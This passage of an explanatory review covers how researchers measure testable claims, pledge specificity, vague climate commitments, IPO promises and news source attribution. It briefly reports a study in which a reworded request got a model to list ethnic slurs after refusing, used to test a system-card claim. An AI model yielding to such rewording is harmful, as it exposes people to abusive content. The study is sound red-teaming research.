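To score a generic fairly, an annotator could look for a quantity elsewhere in the document, such as "Most bird species can fly", which rules out any share of half or less. If the document gives no quantity, the annotator shouldn't supply "most", since that would make the true sentence about ticks false.

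A claim that something exists can be checkable but hardly falsifiable in practice. A photograph could confirm "There is a bridge with a crack wider than 40 centimetres", but refuting it would mean inspecting every bridge in the world. If the claim covers only the 60 bridges in one council's care, it is falsifiable, because an engineer can inspect them all.

No amount of waiting can refute a prediction without a date, such as "This bridge will collapse", or show that a promise without a deadline has been broken. Tetlock and Gardner discuss an open letter from November 2010 in which economists and investors warned the chair of the US Federal Reserve that its planned asset purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". The letter didn't say how much inflation or by when, so years of low inflation could not settle whether the warning was wrong. Context can sometimes supply the date. A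 forecast in an annual budget, for example, usually refers to the coming financial year.

Other claims include a condition that can be used to excuse any failure. If a consultant says an inspection method halves the number of missed cracks "if properly applied", he can blame any disappointing result on how the inspectors applied it. Popper objected to similar defenses of a theory after its predictions had failed. He thought some of Marx's early predictions were testable and had turned out false, but that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. *Karl Popper on the Web* uses the term "immunizing stratagem" for a change to a theory that makes it less testable.

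Conditions are often legitimate, as with a medicine that works only when patients take it daily, but the writer has to say beforehand what proper use involves. For example, if the condition is "if inspectors clean the surface and photograph every joint", an outsider can check whether it was met before looking at the result.

### Rating testability

Researchers have recently tried to rate testability directly. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, built a benchmark of research ideas by language models. Each of four models read 200 groups of four related papers and wrote one proposal for each group. A proposal had to fill in six fields:

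- a gap in the literature
- a hypothesis
- the smallest experiment that could test it
- the measurement that would decide the matter
- a result that would support the hypothesis
- a result that would refute it

The refuting result didn't have to be a number, as long as the comparison and the contrary observation were clear. Another language model compared the proposals in 1,200 pairs, judging each pair twice, the second time with the order reversed. It picked the same winner both times in 950 pairs.

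Falsifiability rarely decided which proposal won. In a closer analysis of 180 judgments, the judge saw a difference in falsifiability in only 33. It did take falsifiability into account, however. When the researchers deliberately spoiled that part of a proposal, the intact version won all 40 comparisons, and the spoiled one lost about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues conclude that falsifiability acts as a minimum standard that nearly all the proposals met. That is plausible, but the form required every model to name a refuting result. Writers of news articles and company reports don't have to name one, so falsifiability would probably vary much more in their work.

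Three computer science students also judged 90 of the pairs, choosing the proposal that would make the better next experiment. Their agreement was low (alpha = 0.238), but they were judging overall preference, so this is weak evidence of how well people can agree on falsifiability alone.

Wu and colleagues needed a simpler judgement to remove forecasting questions that nobody could settle. They prompt a language model to decide whether a third party could answer yes or no "without guessing" and to rate the statement from 1 (not objectively verifiable) to 5 (fully specific). A stated accuracy on a named test passes, but "improves performance" fails unless the source gives a measure, and "comparable" fails unless it is defined.

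Of 4,766 yes-or-no questions based on real results, 2,755 passed both this check and another for faithfulness to the source. Human evaluators, mostly graduate-level researchers, reviewed questions from a random sample of 200 scientific results. The model's precision on yes-or-no questions was 93.7%, which doesn't measure how many good questions it rejected. In one disagreement, a person kept a question about reaching "state-of-the-art performance on multimodal benchmarks", but the model seems right to have rejected it because the question named no benchmark or threshold.

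The best agreement comes from *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), a study of claims about AI safety. It examines 178 statements from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are documents where the developers describe each model's behaviour and safety tests. Three of the researchers decided which statements were claims and whether an outsider could test each claim by prompting the model.

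A short list of rules, applied in order, determined which of the 56 claims were testable. A claim was untestable if it concerned one component in isolation, or if it concerned internal behaviour or a testing process that outsiders couldn't observe. Otherwise, it was testable if it contained a measurable quantity or if some prompt could objectively confirm or contradict it. Twenty-nine claims were testable. Of the other 27, 18 concerned hidden behaviour or tests that outsiders couldn't repeat.

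The researchers then looked for prompts in an existing safety benchmark that would test each claim. They also judged whether the claim would be in trouble if a model refused a harmful request but complied with a reworded version. Agreement fell as the questions moved closer to what would refute a claim:

| Question for the three annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Is this statement a claim? | 0.912 |
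| Can prompts test it? | 0.856 |
| Does this particular prompt test it? | 0.637 |
| Would compliance after a refusal count against it? | 0.457 |

The first two figures are much higher than those for Full Fact's claim types, but the annotators also wrote the study, and the statements came from only two documents. The last question was harder partly because a model's compliance can support a claim. According to one system card, models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". This is close to a claim that such cases exist, so a single case of compliance confirms it. Without a stated rate, it is hard to say how many refusals would refute it.

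Another claim is that Claude Opus 4.8 declines to answer some questions it has enough information to answer, but that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues counted it as a counterexample when the model listed ethnic slurs in response to a reworded request. The developer could object that the claim described results on a particular test of bias, which didn't include such requests. Both readings are testable, but they rule out different things.

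The sixth field of the research proposals requires an observation that would oblige the author to retract the claim. Annotators of ordinary documents could therefore write down such an observation for each claim, instead of only labelling the claim "testable". If two annotators write down incompatible observations, the claim is probably ambiguous, even if both would have called it testable.

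## Specific and vague promises by parties and companies

Promises are the best-developed case for measuring accountability, because the people who make them usually have some control over the outcome, and later events can show whether they kept their word. If a council writes "We will inspect all 60 bridges by 30 June 2027", residents can ask for the inspection records in July, and the council could hardly blame missing inspections on bad luck. If it writes "We will keep our bridges safe", it could claim to have kept that promise in almost any circumstances unless a bridge collapsed.

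Parties and companies only partly control whether they keep their promises. A party that promises 2,000 jobs depends on employers, and a company that promises higher sales depends on its customers, so a broken promise is not proof of dishonesty. But the wording of a promise fixes in advance what would count as keeping it, so annotators can judge how definite the promise is years before the outcome is known.

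### Seven levels of election pledge

Subramanian, Cohn and Baldwin (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Regression for Pledge Specificity Prediction*, rated 12,185 sentences from 22 manifestos by the Australian Labor and Liberal parties for eleven elections between 1980 and 2016. They used a scale that political scientists Gerald Pomper and Susan Lederman published in 1980.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Share of sentences |
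|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not a pledge | A fact, a greeting, or praise or criticism of a policy | "We have modernised Australia's industrial relations system" | 67.0% |
| 2. Rhetorical | An appeal to values that any party might share | "We will put our country first" | 3.5% |
| 3. General | An intangible goal, with no means | "Labor will build a stronger and more productive economy" | 7.8% |
| 4. Continuity | Keeping a current policy | "We will retain the voluntary health insurance system" | 2.5% |
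| 5. Goal | A tangible outcome, with no means | Creating 2,000 jobs in Adelaide | 3.9% |
| 6. Action | The means, but without details | "We pledge to support effective voluntary family planning" | 7.4% |
| 7. Detailed | Clear details of the action | Investing $1 million in the Exeter Community Precinct | 8.0% |

Nearly half of the actual pledges were at the top two levels, and about a third were rhetorical or general. Australian parties therefore made many definite promises, though most of the text around them contained no promises.

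The levels rank pledges by how much a party commits itself to a course of action, which is not quite the same as how easily others could check them. The family planning pledge is at level 6, but a government could claim to "support" family planning just by issuing a leaflet. The pledge of 2,000 jobs is one level lower, although its number could prove the party wrong. The pledge to keep health insurance voluntary is lower still, although a single change in the law would break it.

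Level 1 also includes both empty sentences and checkable ones. The full version of the table's example names the Workplace Relations Act of 1996, which anyone can read. A manifesto that described the party's record in exact detail would get a low average on this scale. That makes sense for a study of pledges, but a measure of accountable writing would need a separate score for factual claims.

Paid online workers labelled the sentences, seeing each one with the two before it, the party's name, the year and which party was in government. At least three workers labelled each sentence, and each worker had to answer at least 70% of a set of test questions correctly. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58, too low even for tentative conclusions. Some of the disagreement may be between neighbouring levels, since a goal pledge with a hint of the means could reasonably be placed at level 5 or 6.

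Subramanian and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the levels. For each sentence, the network gives every level k a probability q_k, and its prediction is the average level weighted by these probabilities:

f = Σ k · q_k

Training reduces the penalty αL_S + L_D. L_S is the squared difference between f and the workers' label, L_D measures how far the probabilities are from a bell curve centred on that label, and α is the weight on L_S. For a sentence at level 6, this penalizes a prediction of level 5 less than a prediction of level 2, whereas an ordinary classifier would penalize both equally.

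The best version was off by 1.71 levels on average, with each level weighted equally, compared with 3 for labeling every sentence "not a pledge". Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the workers' labels, compared with 0.21 for sentence length and 0.18 for SpeciTeller, the general specificity tool trained on news. A likely reason is that two thirds of the sentences were not pledges, but many of those contained names and figures, and a general measure of detail doesn't separate details in a promise from other details.

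Subramanian and colleagues also used the predicted specificity levels to place parties on a left–right scale. The usual method counts how often a manifesto mentions left-wing and right-wing themes. Its rank correlation with positions from surveys of voters or experts was 0.66 in Australia and 0.39 in Britain. Adding specificity alone made the results slightly worse, but also comparing each party's specificity on an issue with that of its rivals raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.45. Parties may well be more specific about the policies they care about most.

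A second test gives much weaker evidence that specificity reflects the issues voters associate with each party. It used regressions with 57 predictors, one for each policy theme, on manifestos by four parties. The voter survey began in 1987, so the test could have included only about 44 manifestos. With more predictors than manifestos, a regression can fit the data almost perfectly even if the predictors are unrelated to the outcome.

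Neither test measures whether the parties kept their pledges. Political scientists have long compared pledges with later policy, but this dataset records only what the parties promised.

### Cheap talk about the climate

Promises in company reports are easier to compare with conduct, because many companies also publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, measured vague commitments in the annual reports of companies in the MSCI World, an index of about 1,500 large companies. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that the speaker loses nothing by making.

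The researchers started with ClimateBERT, a language model that had learned from about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. They trained versions of it to find paragraphs about the climate and decide whether each one contained a commitment and whether it was specific. They applied these classifiers to 14,584 reports for the years 2010 to 2020 and calculated a cheap talk index for each:

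CTI = commitment paragraphs that are not specific / all commitment paragraphs

A report with 20 commitment paragraphs, 8 of them vague, scores 0.4 for vagueness. Dividing by the number of commitments stops long reports from scoring higher just because they are long. But a company that makes one small, exact promise scores 0, while a company that makes 50 exact promises and 50 vague ones scores 0.5, even though the second has given the public far more to hold it to.

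The name of the index also implies that people who make exact promises risk being held to them. But a chief executive who promises to halve emissions by 2045 probably won't be in charge when the promise falls due.

In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues report how the index relates to other facts about the companies. The first four rows below cover 2010 to 2020, and the comparisons allow for differences between industries and years.

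| Compared with the index | Result |
|---|---|
| The company is a target of Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to change | Index lower by about 0.04 to 0.06 |
| The company publicly supports the TCFD, a voluntary framework for reporting climate risks | Index higher by about 0.03 to 0.08 |
| The company has announced a target that the Science Based Targets initiative verifies | No clear difference |
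| The company has more negative environmental news | Index higher |
| Growth in emissions, 2010–2020 | No clear link |
| Growth in emissions, 2017–2020 | Faster growth with a higher index in three of four comparisons |

Companies that supported the TCFD were, if anything, vaguer than those that didn't, which is a warning against treating membership of a reporting scheme as a sign of accountability. Companies under pressure from investors made more exact commitments, but the investors chose which companies to press, so the pressure may not have caused the difference.

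The link between cheap talk and emissions is weaker than the researchers' summary, "Cheap talkers increase emissions more", suggests. It appears in the last four years of the data but not over the full eleven. It is strongest for total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers, over which companies have less control. The data also include estimates as well as reported figures.

The regression compares each year's change in emissions with the index for the same year, so it can't show that companies made vague promises and then failed to act on them. A company whose emissions are already rising has good reason to avoid exact targets, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

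The news results have a similar problem. Companies with more bad news in a given year had a higher index in that year's report, which could mean they were using vague commitments to repair their reputations. A higher index also preceded more bad news the following year, but this link was weak over the whole period (p = 0.08).

*Measuring climate credibility?* looks at later events, but it measures the amount of climate talk, not how specific it is. More climate talk in managers' prepared presentations preceded more news about greenwashing (misleading claims to be environmentally responsible), even after allowing for earlier incidents. This may be because well-known companies both talk more about the climate and attract more journalists. Talk in presentations and talk in answers to questions also had different relationships with later changes in emissions, so the result can depend on which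 part of a call researchers measure.

### Errors in the labels

The cheap talk index depends on judging whether a passage makes a commitment and whether it is specific, and software makes mistakes in both judgements. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested open language models, all now old, on passages that people had labelled for the cheap talk study. The best scores were 0.71 for recognising commitments and 0.79 for recognising specificity, where 1 is perfect. These models had at most five examples to learn from, so classifiers trained on the labels could do better.

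Such errors make companies look more alike than they are. Suppose a classifier correctly recognises 80% of vague commitments and 80% of specific ones. A company with a true index of 0.2 would score 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and a company with a true index of 0.6 would score 0.56. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24. If the errors are random, the real links between vagueness and other behaviour could be stronger than the published ones. If the classifier does worse on some industries' jargon, the results could show links that don't exist.

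*Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies and found that software was close to perfect at some tasks, such as recognising that a text is about the climate. Distinguishing specific from vague commitments remained hard, and the review points to low agreement between annotators, unclear definitions and small datasets as reasons. It also found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases. Researchers can measure how vague a company's commitments are, but without such a dataset they can't test whether vague commitments identify companies that mislead.

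### Exact reports from heavy emitters

*Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) used the same classifiers and reached a result that complicates the view that exactness is a sign of good conduct. The researchers examined one recent report from each of 828 companies listed in the United States, and classified the paragraphs containing keywords such as "net zero" and "carbon footprint". By their count, 86.5% of the companies stated climate commitments and 77.6% gave specific disclosures.

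Both figures depend on a cut-off. A report counted as committed if more than 40% of its selected paragraphs contained commitments, and as specific if more than 40% were specific. A report could still count as specific when 59% of those paragraphs were general. The specific paragraphs didn't have to be the ones with the commitments, so a company could make vague promises in 41% of the paragraphs, describe its current emissions exactly in another 41%, and have its report count as both committed and specific. The cheap talk index avoids this problem because it measures whether the commitments themselves are specific.

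The choice of cut-off may matter a great deal. One part of the paper reports that 70.3% of companies are committed and that specificity reaches at most 38.9% among the largest companies, but the tables give 95.2% for that group. The lower figures may come from an earlier version with stricter rules.

The tables suggest that companies with high emissions make more specific disclosures than companies with low emissions. In the lowest of eight classes for direct emissions, 66.3% of companies gave specific disclosures, and in the highest class all of them did. Hassani and colleagues had expected the opposite, because companies with low emissions have good results to show.

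This doesn't mean that companies that use more specific language behave worse. Large companies were also more specific, and they tend to emit more because they produce more. Heavy emitters face more questions from regulators and investors, so they may have less freedom to be vague. Still, a reader can't infer low emissions from specific language. The researchers also tried to estimate companies' emissions from the features of their reports and concluded that it wasn't feasible, because the reports were too similar.

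The study compares the wording of one report per company with how much that company emits. It therefore has no evidence on what companies did after making their commitments, including whether they reduced their emissions.

### Names and numbers in risk warnings

American companies must also describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. Regulators have had the same complaint about these warnings, even though they aren't promises. For example, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told a building materials company that its warning about pension assets was "too broad and generic", because the risk didn't seem particular to that company.

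Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how exact these warnings were with a simple count:

Specificity = named entities / words

Software finds the entities, which are percentages, sums of money, times, dates, and the names of people, places and organisations. Hope and colleagues compare "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" with "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier". The first scores 0.22 because two of its nine words are entities, while the second has none. Accounting students scored a random sample of warnings by hand, and their scores correlated highly with the software's.

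When a report's warnings were more specific, the company's share price moved more and investors traded more shares in the three days around publication. Hope and colleagues checked whether companies that write specific warnings simply tend to have larger price movements. They compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the warnings in annual reports. They found no link, which makes it more likely that investors were reacting to the text.

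A stronger test used forecasts by analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share as well as their main estimate. A wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values should mean the analyst expects the price to be hard to predict. The gap predicted how far the price would be from the main estimate a year later, but only for companies with more specific warnings. Specific warnings seem to have helped analysts judge risk, although those companies may also have been easier to analyse for other reasons.

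These results show that specific warnings were useful, but not that the companies were candid. Companies with more to lose from informing their competitors wrote less specific warnings, so a vague warning can protect a trade secret as well as hide a problem. Specificity can also influence readers directly. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which more specific warnings about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest.

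### When a promise falls due

The most important date in a promise is the one on which others can check it, but a count of names and numbers treats it like any other date. *ML-Promise*, a multilingual dataset that Seki, Shu and colleagues published in 2025, therefore labels this date in promises from companies' environmental and social reports. It also records whether the company gives evidence for a promise and how clear that evidence is.

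A company might promise to run entirely on renewable electricity by 2030 and support this with a signed contract for a wind farm. Another might make the same promise and support it with a photograph of a wind turbine. The promises are equally specific, but only the contract gives readers something to check before 2030.

*ESGPT* (2026), a language model for environmental, social and governance reports, has the similar task of sorting promises by when someone could verify them: already, in less than two years, in two to five years, or in more than five years. A fifth label is for passages that contain no promise or verifiable action. The longest category includes most targets for 2050. Even if these are exact, readers can't check for decades whether the company has met them. Adding an intermediate target for 2030 would improve accountability more than making the final target more precise.

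### Following up claims in stock market filings

None of these labels shows whether companies kept their promises. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues checked this in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (November 2026). Before a company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a long document describing its business and plans.

Three annotators independently read each of 50 such filings from 2011 to 2025 and marked claims about the future. The researchers kept the 5,066 claims that at least two annotators had marked, about 100 per filing. About 42% concerned finances and growth, and a quarter concerned market opportunities. The rest were about products, how the company was run, or its social mission.

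Annotators then examined 1,000 of these claims more closely. They first judged how directly later evidence could settle each one:

| Verifiability | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Directly verifiable | Launching a particular product in a particular country by a stated quarter | 282 (28.2%) |
| Indirectly verifiable | "We aim to expand into international markets." | 571 (57.1%) |
| Aspirational | "We strive to revolutionize sustainable living." | 147 (14.7%) |

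They also looked for the outcome in the companies' later filings:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 369 (36.9%) |
| Partially delivered | 296 (29.6%) |
| Not delivered | 31 (3.1%) |
| Reversed: the company abandoned or contradicted the claim | 7 (0.7%) |
| Indeterminate | 297 (29.7%) |

Annotators could not label a claim "not delivered" just because they found no evidence, or before its deadline had passed. They labeled those claims "indeterminate", along with claims too vague to assess.

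Only 38 of the 703 claims with a definite outcome failed outright, but the evidence came almost entirely from the companies' own filings. A company has more reason to announce a successful product launch than to mention one that never happened, so many failures may have been counted as indeterminate. Kannan and colleagues also chose filings with letters from founders or chief executives, which contain a lot of aspirational language, so the proportions don't represent companies in general.

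Not all of the claims were promises. One company said it expected "intense competition to continue", which is a forecast about other companies. If competition had eased, nobody would have accused the company of breaking a promise.

Language models did poorly at finding the claims. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest F1 of the ten models tested (27.6), found about 66% of them, but only 17% of the passages it picked out matched a claim the annotators had marked. Some of the mismatches were reasonable, because the models' instructions and the annotators' decisions differed on what counted as a claim. The models were also mostly small or old, so stronger ones might do better.

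Nine of the ten models were worst at finding claims about how the company would run itself. GPT-6 Luna, for example, missed a board's goal of developing senior leaders and planning for their succession. This is a serious gap for measuring accountability because a company has far more control over its board than over its market.

Judging outcomes was hard too. The best model's labels matched the annotators' on 44.1% of the 1,000 claims, while labelling every claim "delivered" would have matched on 36.9%. Totals can hide disagreement on individual claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 37.5% of the claims as delivered, almost the same share as the annotators, but its labels matched theirs on only 35.1% of the claims.

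### Do companies keep checkable promises more often?

Each of the 1,000 records in the IPO study has labels for both verifiability and outcome, but Kannan and colleagues do not report how many claims at each level of verifiability came true. Anyone with the data could count them. The published totals don't show this, because they are compatible with companies having delivered all 282 of the directly verifiable claims or none of them.

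The breakdown by subject only weakly suggests that companies deliver on specific claims more often than on vague ones. Companies delivered 47.1% of claims about finances and growth, which often involve figures, but claims about their social mission came second at 39.7%. Claims about market opportunities came last at 25.8%.

A simple count could also mislead in either direction. Annotators could label a claim "indeterminate" if it was too vague to assess, so a smaller share of vague claims would tend to be labeled "delivered" even if companies worked just as hard on them. But exact claims can fail in more ways. Suppose one company aims "to expand into international markets" and opens an office in Canada. Another promises offices in Germany, Japan and Brazil by the end of 2027 but opens only the first two. An annotator would probably label the first claim "delivered" and the second "partially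 delivered", although the second company expanded more.

A fairer test would compare companies that made exact promises with companies that made vague promises about the same thing, and measure what they all did in the same way. For expansion abroad, it could count the countries each company entered in the three years after its promise. For the climate, it could use the change in emissions after each report and allow for how fast emissions were already growing. It would also need records that the companies didn't write, such as business registers or measurements by regulators.

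## Named sources and attribution

When a company reports that it kept a promise and names the outside auditor who checked, readers can ask the auditor instead of relying only on the company's word.

Naming a source tells a sceptical reader where to start checking a claim. Sentence A from the bridge example attributes its figure to "the council's audit of 12 March 2024", so a resident can ask the council for the audit. Attribution also moves part of the responsibility from the writer to the source. If the auditors miscounted, the mistake is theirs, and the writer only has to show that the audit contains the figure.

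Writers can misuse attribution. Suppose a newspaper wants to repeat the rumour in sentence F, that the council cancelled every bridge inspection to pay for the mayor's car. It could find a shopkeeper who believes the rumour and quote him by name. Its report of what he said would be true even if the rumour was false. So naming a source adds someone who may turn out to be wrong, but it can make the writer less accountable.

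Dropping an attribution can make an opinion look like a fact. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM a reporting task based on 300 documents about American lawsuits and policy on TikTok. The tools added unsupported descriptions of sources and turned attributed opinions into general statements. Most of the tools' errors did not involve invented names or numbers. If "The company's lawyer argued that the ban was unlawful" becomes "The ban was unlawful", the sentence sounds more definite, but readers no longer know whose opinion it is.

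### Grades of attribution

Some attributions help a reader much more than others. The second and last examples below come from sentences A and D, and the rest are invented.

| Attribution | Example | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Linked document | "Page 9 of the council's audit", with a link | Open it and compare |
| Named document, no link | "The council's audit of 12 March 2024" | Search for it or request a copy |
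| Named person with a role | "Maria Lund, the council's chief bridge engineer" | Ask her |
| Described but unnamed person | "An official who helped to write the audit" | Judge whether the official would know, and ask the writer for more |
| Vague group | "Some experts" | Almost nothing |

Sentence B, which begins "The audit suggests", belongs with A if the document has already identified the audit. Otherwise it is much weaker, because a council may publish several audits. A date doesn't always identify a document either. *FactAppeal* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025), a study of how news articles support factual claims, gives the example of "a 2013 study" on peppermint oil, which it labels as an unnamed source although the year makes it look exact.

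Sentences C, E and F don't attribute their claims to anyone, so responsibility stays with whoever published them. If E, which gives the thickness of a hinge pin, appears in the manufacturer's repair manual, the manufacturer is responsible for it. If F circulates as an unsigned message, nobody is. A scorer therefore has to look at the author and publisher as well as the sentence. "Some experts say" can be worse than no attribution, because it takes responsibility away from the writer without giving it to anyone else.

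People can label types of sources quite consistently. In *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles* (Spangher, Youn and colleagues, 2024), two annotators sorted 425 sources into types such as named individuals, unnamed individuals, named groups and documents. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.84, compared with 0.58 for linguists judging whether claims made in Israel's parliament were worth checking. One annotator was a former journalist who had trained the other for a month, so annotators with less preparation might agree less.

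Mor-Lan and colleagues found that 64% of the sources in their sample of English-language news sentences were named. In *Tale of two requesters*, Wagner and Cuillier (2024) cite an older estimate that public records make up nearly a fifth of the sources in newspaper stories.

### Finding sources automatically

Software can find a source fairly easily when a sentence contains quotation marks and a verb such as "said". Many sentences in news articles have neither. A report that the Hong Kong stock market has been falling for weeks is based on share prices, and a report that a government imposed a curfew is based on a public order. A reporter who describes warm applause for a speaker at a party congress probably heard it in person.

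*Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of news sentences attributed to their sources. A trained journalist and an undergraduate labelled 1,304 articles, making about 28,000 attributions. They attributed a sentence to a source if the article stated or implied where its facts came from. On 50 articles that they both labelled, their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.85 on whether a sentence had a source and 0.82 on which source it was.

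The best system worked in two steps. A classifier used the whole article to pick out the sentences that seemed to have a source. A version of GPT-3, trained on the labelled articles, then received the article and each of these sentences and identified the source or indicated that there was none. The system was right 83% of the time overall, but its accuracy depended on how the journalist had obtained the information.

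| Where the information came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct quotation | 92.3% |
| Indirect quotation | 92.9% |
| Statement or public speech | 92.9% |
| Email or social media post | 91.0% |
| Published work or press report | 78.2% |
| Other | 68.3% |

The two annotators agreed less on these categories (kappa 0.45), so the breakdown is rough. The contrast is starker for an older method that looks for about 1,000 word patterns. Its F1 in detecting sentences with a source was 85.0 for direct quotations and 3.0 for the "other" category. A list of speaking verbs can't identify a source that readers have to infer, such as the public record left by a curfew.

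A measure of accountability shouldn't give an article full credit for a source it doesn't name. A journalist may know which office keeps the curfew order, but many readers won't. Software that infers the source should also record whether the article names it.

The share of sentences with a source also depends on how much of the article annotators consider. Spangher and colleagues found sources for about half of the sentences, using the whole article and counting implied sources. In Mor-Lan and colleagues' data, statements without a source were nearly twice as common as statements with one, partly because their annotators labelled each sentence separately. If a writer names an audit once and then describes its findings for three paragraphs, annotators using the second method would label most of those sentences as unsourced.

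Since 2023, progress has been clearest for quoted speech. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) describes a system that attributes quotations in novels to the right character with 94.5% accuracy. It is more than 1,000 times faster than methods based on large language models, which makes it practical for large collections. But it starts from quotations, so it doesn't determine whether an ordinary sentence has a source.

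In newer work on news, Mor-Lan and colleagues labelled 3,226 sentences for whether a claim has a source, whether the source is named, and whether it is a witness, an official, an expert, a document or something else. They also distinguished quotations that support a claim from quotations that only report a remark, a difference that a count of quoted names would not show. For example, they treated a sentence reporting Elon Musk's remark that a rocket would one day land on Mars as news about Musk, not as a claim with Musk as its source.

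Their best model had an average F1 of 0.73 across 18 labels, with 0.77 for named sources and 0.65 for unnamed ones. The labels don't link each source to its claim, so if a sentence contains two claims and one source, they may not show which claim the source supports.

Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, tested whether language models could annotate sourcing from written instructions alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of six models, found 76.6% of the 557 sourced statements in 34 articles. This figure is recall, so it doesn't account for false positives. With early versions of the instructions, models often identified the person quoted in a leaked document as the source, instead of the person who leaked it.

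The models did worst at finding the words that explain why a source is in the story, such as a description of someone as the parent of an affected child. Gemini 1.5 Pro's match rate for these explanations was 37%. All the models in these news studies are old, and current ones would probably do better. The results can't be compared directly with the 83% from 2023 because the texts, labels and measures differ.

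### Credibility signals in articles

Attribution is one of many signals that people can use to judge an article. *A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018), a small study by the Credibility Coalition, divides these signals into content signals, which come from the article alone, and context signals, which require outside sources or information about the article, such as its metadata. Attribution involves both, because a reader can see from the article whether it names a source but has to look elsewhere to learn whether the source exists and supports the claim. Trained people had to judge the study's signals, which makes the signals hard to apply to millions of pages.

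Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, automated a different set of signals. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 websites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, 100 each of low, medium and high credibility. A language model labelled every article for factual accuracy, propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines, using web searches to check the facts. A decision tree then predicted each site's rating from the labels, without being given the site's name.

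Newer articles counted for more. An article from year y had the weight

w = 1 / (y_latest − y + 1)

where y_latest is the year of the site's most recent article. With this weighting, the system predicted 88% of the ratings correctly, compared with 83% without it. It reached 92% on 60 sites with articles published after the language model's release.

The weighting can also magnify a mistake. One site had an article from 2025 and four from 2016. The recent article had a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so it supplied 71% of the total weight. The language model wrongly labelled it factual, which raised the site's rating from medium to high credibility. In another error, the system gave a high rating to Fox News, which the rating service considers low in credibility, because the dataset contained only one Fox article and it was neutral and accurate. The researchers found no such errors among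 sites with at least eight articles.

These results show that labels for individual articles can predict an outlet's rating, but naming sources was not one of the signals, so they are not evidence about it. The labels for factual accuracy also depended on evidence from outside the articles. The system was predicting ratings from a service that emphasises factual accuracy and bias, so signals for those two qualities should predict its ratings especially well.

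### How named sources affect readers

Readers generally find a story more believable when it cites a source. In an experiment described in *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories*, 48 people rated online stories with quotations higher for credibility and quality than identical stories without them. That comparison can't separate the effect of naming a source from the effect of reading someone's own words.

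Duncan, Culver and colleagues (2019) separately varied whether a political story named its source, whether it quoted the source directly, and what political connection the source had to the story. Each change had little or no effect by itself, but certain combinations affected how credible people found the story. Naming a source therefore does not add a fixed amount of trust to every story.

The kind of source matters too. *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources* (Sparks and Wagner, 2025) reports experiments on official and other sources. According to the Brechner Center's summary, *Study* (2025), 1,210 US residents took part in an online test with stories about bridge safety, food recalls and water quality. They found stories more credible and informative when the information came from public records than when it came from academic experts, social media or no source.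 Stories that cited social media did no better than stories that cited no source.

How easily readers could check a source doesn't fully explain their trust in it here. A public social media post may be one click away, while a record obtained through a freedom of information request can take weeks to get, but readers may reasonably think the official record is more likely to be accurate. Sparks and Wagner note that using ordinary people as sources might lower the perceived value of a story, though a resident who lives under the bridge sometimes knows more than the council. The topics were apolitical, so the results might differ for a partisan dispute.

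The clearest warning about named sources comes from *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,580 British WhatsApp users. Each person saw a realistic message about climate change or voter identification. The message was true or false, and it either carried the BBC News logo and web address or named no source. Participants rated its accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

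| | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to BBC News | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| No source | 1.84 | 1.65 |

On average, the BBC label raised a message's rating by about 0.2 points, and being true raised it by 0.16. Both effects were small, each explaining less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The researchers found no sign that the label helped people tell true messages from false ones. People believed a false message with the label about as much as a true message without it.

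Vaccari and colleagues also describe responses to false messages with the label as statistically indistinguishable from responses to true messages. That is a little strong when the true messages also had the label, because the gap of 0.13 points is very close to the usual threshold for significance, judging by the published confidence intervals.

The label also reduced people's stated likelihood of asking the sender for more information, from 1.78 without it to 1.55 with it on a scale from 0 to 4. Their stated likelihood of searching online to check the message was about the same in both groups. A named source makes checking possible, but in this experiment it seems to have reassured people instead. Participants reported only what they would do in an imagined conversation. The BBC is also unusually trusted, so lesser-known names may have weaker effects.

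### When a source can't have a name

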